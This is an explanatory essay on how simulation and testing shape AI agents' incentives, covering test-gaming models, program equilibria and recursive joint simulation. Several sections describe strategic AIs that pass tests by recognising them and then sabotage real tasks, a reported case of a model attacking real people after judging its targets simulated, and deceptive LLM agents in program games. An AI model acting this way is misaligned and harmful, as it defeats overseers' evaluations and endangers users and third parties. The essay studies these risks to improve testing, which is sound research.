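If the agent can recognise the simulation, it invests there, steals in the real run, and gets 3 every time. Even a clue that doesn't identify the simulation is useful. If the two runs carry different labels, assigned at random, the agent can plan to steal under one label and invest under the other. The theft falls in the real run half the time, so the agent gets 3/2 on average.

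*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a larger case. A company has built an AI coding assistant and wants to know whether it will write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and will release the assistant for 10,000 tasks only if none of the tests turns up a security hole. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write insecure code once released.

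A naive argument for safety assumes that a misaligned AI sabotages each task with some fixed probability, say 1%. Such an AI would be very unlikely to pass 1,000 tests, so a clean record would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000.

But a strategic AI chooses how often to sabotage. If it can always recognise a test, it writes secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code afterwards. An aligned AI would also have passed, so the chance of misalignment is still 50%.

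An agent doesn't have to be clever to behave differently when it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to keep out those that replicated too fast by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except in those episodes.

At the other extreme, the company might make its tests indistinguishable from real work. Suppose the AI gets a payoff of 1 for each act of sabotage after release and nothing for honest work. Its best policy is to sabotage each task with probability 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants about 10 security holes in the 10,000 real tasks. A clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 27%, far from the naive figure, but the tests also make the AI behave well nearly all the time. If the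 AI values each honest task at more than 1/1,001 of an act of sabotage, its best policy is never to sabotage anything.

The results are less intuitive when the AI can sometimes tell whether a task is a test. In a model that Kovařík and colleagues take from earlier work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, each task contains proof that it is a test, proof that it is real, or no clue either way. Suppose no test contains proof that it is a test, but one real task in a hundred contains proof that it is real. With the payoffs above, the AI does best to sabotage the tasks that contain this proof and write secure code in all the others. It passes all 1,000 tests and then sabotages about 100 of the 10,000 real tasks, and running more tests would not change this.

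If instead tests often contain clues that they are tests, but real tasks rarely contain clues that they are real, then a task without clues is probably real, and the AI may do best to sabotage it. Some tests also contain no clues, so the company can catch the AI sabotaging those, and running more tests can help. Realistic tests are therefore not enough if real work has features that the tests can't imitate.

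The company must also notice sabotage when it happens. If the AI can serve its own goals in a way that looks just like honest work, it will never work honestly, in tests or afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the model with perfect tests that enough testing can make the harm as small as one likes.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, build a benchmark for algorithms with 61 problems, some of them about testing agents in simulation. They distinguish two benefits of testing: it screens out some misaligned agents, and it leads the rest to behave well most of the time. Their testing problems can include several scenarios, as when a company tests a self-driving car in the city and on the motorway. An agent may then behave perfectly in one scenario to preserve its chance to misbehave in another.

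Finding an agent's best strategy in such problems is NP-hard in general. On a testing problem with about four million positions, a leading commercial solver did not finish within four hours. A variant of regret matching, a method used in poker programs, took about seven minutes to find a strategy that small adjustments would not noticeably improve. That strategy may not be the agent's best, but the method makes it possible to analyse test designs much larger than the examples above.

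### Do current models suspect that they are being tested?

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic investigated its recent models and found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 to be the most aware of their own situation.

How much a model's suspicion of being tested undermines the test depends on whether the suspicion is accurate and whether the model acts on it. A model that suspects a test just as often in real use can't tell the difference, so its good behaviour should carry over. cheema also discusses Anthropic's evidence on whether models act on their suspicions. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between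 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

An agent that suspects a test may behave better or worse. In the models above, it behaves better because it wants to pass. An earlier AI model, Mythos 5, did the reverse in July 2026, when it tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation that did not involve them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

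### When the tested agent is not the one you meet

Bobble could also cheat by giving Alice's programmer the code of an honest AI and then running a different one. It would not need to write an AI that recognises the sandbox.

Companies have used both methods with ordinary products. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues recount that HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them several months after a firmware update. HP had programmed this delay, which made detection less likely.

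If Bobble can swap the code without Alice noticing, it gains by doing so whenever a good report would persuade her to trust it. Alice knows this, so a good report doesn't persuade her, and she walks out without paying for one. A simulation is useful to her only if she can check that the program she tested is the one that will handle her money.

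## What happens when the agents can simulate each other?

So far, only one side could simulate the other. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each send a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program can run the other. The table lists the payoffs, with Alice's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alice defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

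Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Without simulation, both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Alice could send a program that runs Bob's and copies whatever it does, which would give Bob a good reason to cooperate. But if Bob sends the same kind of program, Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on, so neither ever chooses an action.

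*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses randomness to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program and copies its action. If both players submit this program, some program in the chain of simulations eventually cooperates outright. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up to the real programs. With ε at 5%, the chain is 19 simulations deep on average.

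Suppose Bob sends a program that defects with probability *d* instead. Alice's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the move it simulates, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*. Bob gains *d* from his own defections and loses 3(1 − ε)*d* from Alice's, so he gains overall only if ε is above 2/3. Alice's program works like tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, except that the earlier moves happen only in simulation.

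### Programs that recognise their own copies

Game theorists call this kind of interaction a program game. Each player submits a program that can read or run the other players' programs before choosing an action. The earliest work on program games, from the 1980s, used a simpler method than simulation. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used such programs to prove a folk theorem, under which nearly every feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than a guaranteed minimum.

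If players cooperate only when their programs are identical, an extra space in one player's code is enough to make them defect. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs follow the same rule, yet they defect against each other. Oesterheld's own program responds only to what the opponent does, so the wording of the code doesn't matter.

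Oesterheld's earlier program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move, also cooperates with programs built on a different principle. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This is immediate to prove against the earlier program, which always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates, so both programs cooperate. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against both.

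Oesterheld's program also cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, when it could get 4 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this weakness is hard to fix and may not be such a loss. Bob might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that simulates Alice's program playing against the unconditional cooperator. So when Alice's program meets the unconditional cooperator, it may be in a simulation whose result determines how Bob's other program will treat it.

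### Watching a simulation together

In recursive joint simulation, both agents see a simulation of their whole interaction before they act, instead of each simulating the other separately. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a device that runs this simulation and shows it to them.

A single simulation would not lead the agents to cooperate. Suppose the device shows Alice's and Bob's agents how their copies played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the copies had no device of their own. An agent that has watched the simulation knows that it is the real agent and that nobody will see its choice before acting. It does better to defect whatever the copies did, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

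So the device has to be available inside the simulation as well. Each time the agents reach the game, the device runs a further simulation with probability *p* and otherwise runs none. Suppose it runs two simulations, one inside the other, and then stops. The pair of copies at the deepest level has no simulation to watch and acts first. The pair above them watches this and acts, and then the real agents watch both simulations and act. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs, but an agent that has watched two simulations can't tell whether it is real or whether another pair is watching it.

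Playing this game is equivalent to playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. With rounds numbered from zero, the real interaction is round *t* if the device allows simulation *t* times and then blocks it, which happens with probability *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*). Only the real round counts toward payoffs, so a player's average payoff is the sum, over all rounds, of *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*) times the average payoff of the actions in round *t*.

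In an ordinary repeated game where every round has a payoff and another round follows with probability *p*, the players reach round *t* with probability *p*ᵗ. If we multiply all payoffs by 1 − *p*, which doesn't change anyone's incentives, the average payoff is the same sum as before. In both games, a player in round *t* has seen all the earlier rounds and doesn't know whether there will be another. The two games therefore have the same strategies, average payoffs and equilibria.

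This means that strategies for repeated games carry over. One of them is grim trigger, which cooperates as long as every earlier round shows cooperation and defects forever after a defection. Suppose both agents use it, and one of them has seen only cooperation so far. If it keeps cooperating, its owner gets 3. If it defects, it is real with probability 1 − *p* and its owner gets 4. Otherwise it is a copy, every pair above it sees the defection and defects too, and its owner gets 1. The average payoff from defecting is

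4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Defecting earns no more than 3 when *p* is at least 1/3. If the device runs the simulation 99% of the time, defecting earns 1.03. Oesterheld's program runs a further simulation with probability 1 − ε, so the same threshold applies to 1 − ε.

### Which outcomes become possible

The folk theorem for repeated games also applies to recursive joint simulation. Any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others can hold it down to is the outcome of some equilibrium, if *p* is close enough to 1. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player must get more than 1.

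Many of these equilibria are unfair. Alice's agent might have to cooperate in every round while Bob's cooperates in only two rounds out of five, which gives Alice about 1.2 and Bob about 3.6. If Alice's agent ever defects, Bob's defects from then on, and Alice gets about 1. Mutual defection throughout is also still an equilibrium, and in some other games the new equilibria include outcomes worse than any the players would reach without simulation. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often see folk theorems as good news, but that theorems allowing almost any outcome also allow many very bad ones.

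Kovarik and colleagues reply that players would have to opt in by delegating their decision to an agent that the device can simulate. They expect players to do this only if everyone stands to gain. That would protect players from ending up worse off than in the ordinary game, but it wouldn't make the outcome fair, because Alice would still accept 1.2 if the alternative were 1.

The theorem also requires that the agents never know they have reached the last round. Suppose the budget allows at most three simulations, each of which the device runs with probability 0.8 if it gets that far. The probabilities of a further simulation are then 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and the four possible rounds have these chances of being the real one:

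| Simulations watched | Chance that this round is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |

If the agents know that at most three simulations can be run, an agent that has watched three knows it is real, so it defects. An agent that has watched two knows that any agents above it will defect regardless, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to agents that have watched one or none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any known limit therefore prevents cooperation, however high it is. Cooperation can survive if the limit is uncertain, for example because a human operator has to start each simulation and will at some point lose patience. In some other games, even a fixed number of rounds can support better outcomes.

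### How it looks to an agent inside

The argument so far is from the point of view of the owners, who choose their agents' strategies in advance. But an agent that has just watched two simulations may ask how likely it is to be real itself. Kovarik and colleagues show that it should put the probability of being *n* levels below reality at *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*), however many simulations it has watched, so the chance that it is real (*n* = 0) is 1 − *p*. A player in the repeated game assigns the same probability to there being exactly *n* more rounds, so the agent and this player weigh the future consequences of a defection in the same way.

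An agent that has counted the simulations knows which round it is in, and each round happens at most once. Its situation is like that of Sleeping Beauty, whom researchers wake once or twice depending on a coin toss, after someone tells her that this is her first waking. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe before she is told. "Thirders" give a probability of 1/3 to the toss that leads to a single waking, and "halfers" give it 1/2. Once she is told, thirders raise their probability to 1/2, which agrees with the "double halfers", who stay at 1/2. "Single halfers" move to 2/3.

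Thirders and double halfers therefore agree here, and the general versions of both rules give *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*). Single halfing gives a different answer because it favours possibilities in which the agent acts fewer times. It gives odd answers even in ordinary games where nobody forgets anything. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two, a single halfer in the first round puts the chance of a second round at only 1/3.

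The dispute between thirders and double halfers would matter again if the agents had to consent to each further simulation. An agent would then face the same decision several times without knowing how often it had faced it before.

### Can a simulation be good enough?

All this assumes that agents can't tell a simulation from reality. One objection is that no simulation could be this convincing, even in principle, perhaps because conscious beings can tell that they are conscious and simulated beings can't be conscious. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this objection holds for humans. But an AI agent already runs on a computer and receives its environment as a stream of bits, which a simulation can in principle reproduce exactly. Developers also routinely test simple agents that can't tell the test from real use.

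Kovarik and colleagues take more seriously the practical objection that a capable agent might be able to run an experiment that exposes the simulation. Some current models already suspect when they are being tested. The paper argues that the difficulty depends on the task as well as the agent, and gives an example in which the authors see no problem.

Alice and Bob are each willing to give a lot to a charity if the other does, but each worries the other will free-ride. They authorise a trusted third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. Alice and Bob each submit a program that takes the list of outcomes from earlier simulations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. Alice's program could donate $100,000 if Bob's did so in every earlier simulation, and nothing otherwise.

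Unless Cecile's computer has a security flaw, neither program can tell whether it is the top-level one, because it only ever receives a list of numbers. But if the agents had to make the payments themselves from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that simulation gets sharply harder as agents interact more with the outside world.

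### Three or more players

The joint device works for any number of players, but Oesterheld's program may never finish when there are three. If each program has a 5% chance (ε) of cooperating without simulating anyone, and otherwise simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. The simulations therefore tend to multiply faster than they stop, and a program has only about a 5% chance of ever finishing.

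Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain why simulating only one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always solve this. In their example, players 2 and 3 can each give all three players 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can leave them alone, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6.

Player 2 or 3 gains a further 5 by defecting, so deterring it requires both a penalty of 3 from player 1 and a retaliatory defection that takes away another 3. But if player 1 runs only player 2's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for doing so. If player 1 guesses wrong, it rewards the player who defected first.

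The solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03 and ε is 0.05. The first number below ε is the third, so the real programs treat the interaction as round three. Each of them simulates all the programs twice, once with the first number removed from the list, which puts the copies in round two, and once with the first two removed, which puts them in round one. Every copy stops at the same point in the list, so the process always ends. The simulations show each program what all the programs did in every earlier round, so it can identify which program defected first.

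The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but nearly all of them are duplicates, so a program can save the results and reuse them. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs, which in effect carry out a recursive joint simulation without a central device.

This takes more coordination than Oesterheld's original program. The match with a repeated game is exact only if all the programs use the same source of random numbers and the same ε, although they still stop if their values of ε differ. They also have to punish any program that uses private random numbers, and recognise when another program is defecting only to punish this. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that punishing private randomisation would be too strict in some games, since a player may have a harmless reason for it, such as choosing a password.

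### What is out of reach without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, the results of its simulations are independent of what the other programs actually do and of the results of their simulations. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

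With shared randomness, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium, because any two can both hire lawyers whenever they see the third defect. Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can submit a program that uses its private random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. Each of the other two sees a defection at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 it gets from cooperating. If the others punished it by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 would still get more than 10.

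Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulating each other cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, at least if they don't punish other players by running forever. Full cooperation is possible without shared randomness if the programs recognise exact copies of themselves.

The full folk theorem still holds in games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff. These games include the Prisoner's Dilemma above and the three-player example, where cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

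Letting only one side simulate can also help. In one trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and can keep it all or return $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4. As with the agent that could invest or steal its user's money, player 2 would still sometimes keep everything if tested once, but two tests are enough to make it return the $4 every time. It is still an open question which outcomes simulation-based programs can reach in general without shared randomness.

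### Language models that write the programs

Program games used to be almost entirely theoretical, but language models can now write and read the programs. To test how well models understand such code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked them whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names and comments hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that randomise.

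*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with publishing the idea first.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coin-collecting game on a grid.

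All three types generally earned the most against the cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers used the average payoffs to model a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

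These results are only weak evidence about what access to code adds, because players can sustain cooperation over ten rounds through ordinary reciprocity. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. In one run of the coin game, a deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's next move, but the program used a simple greedy model of the opponent instead of running the opponent's code.
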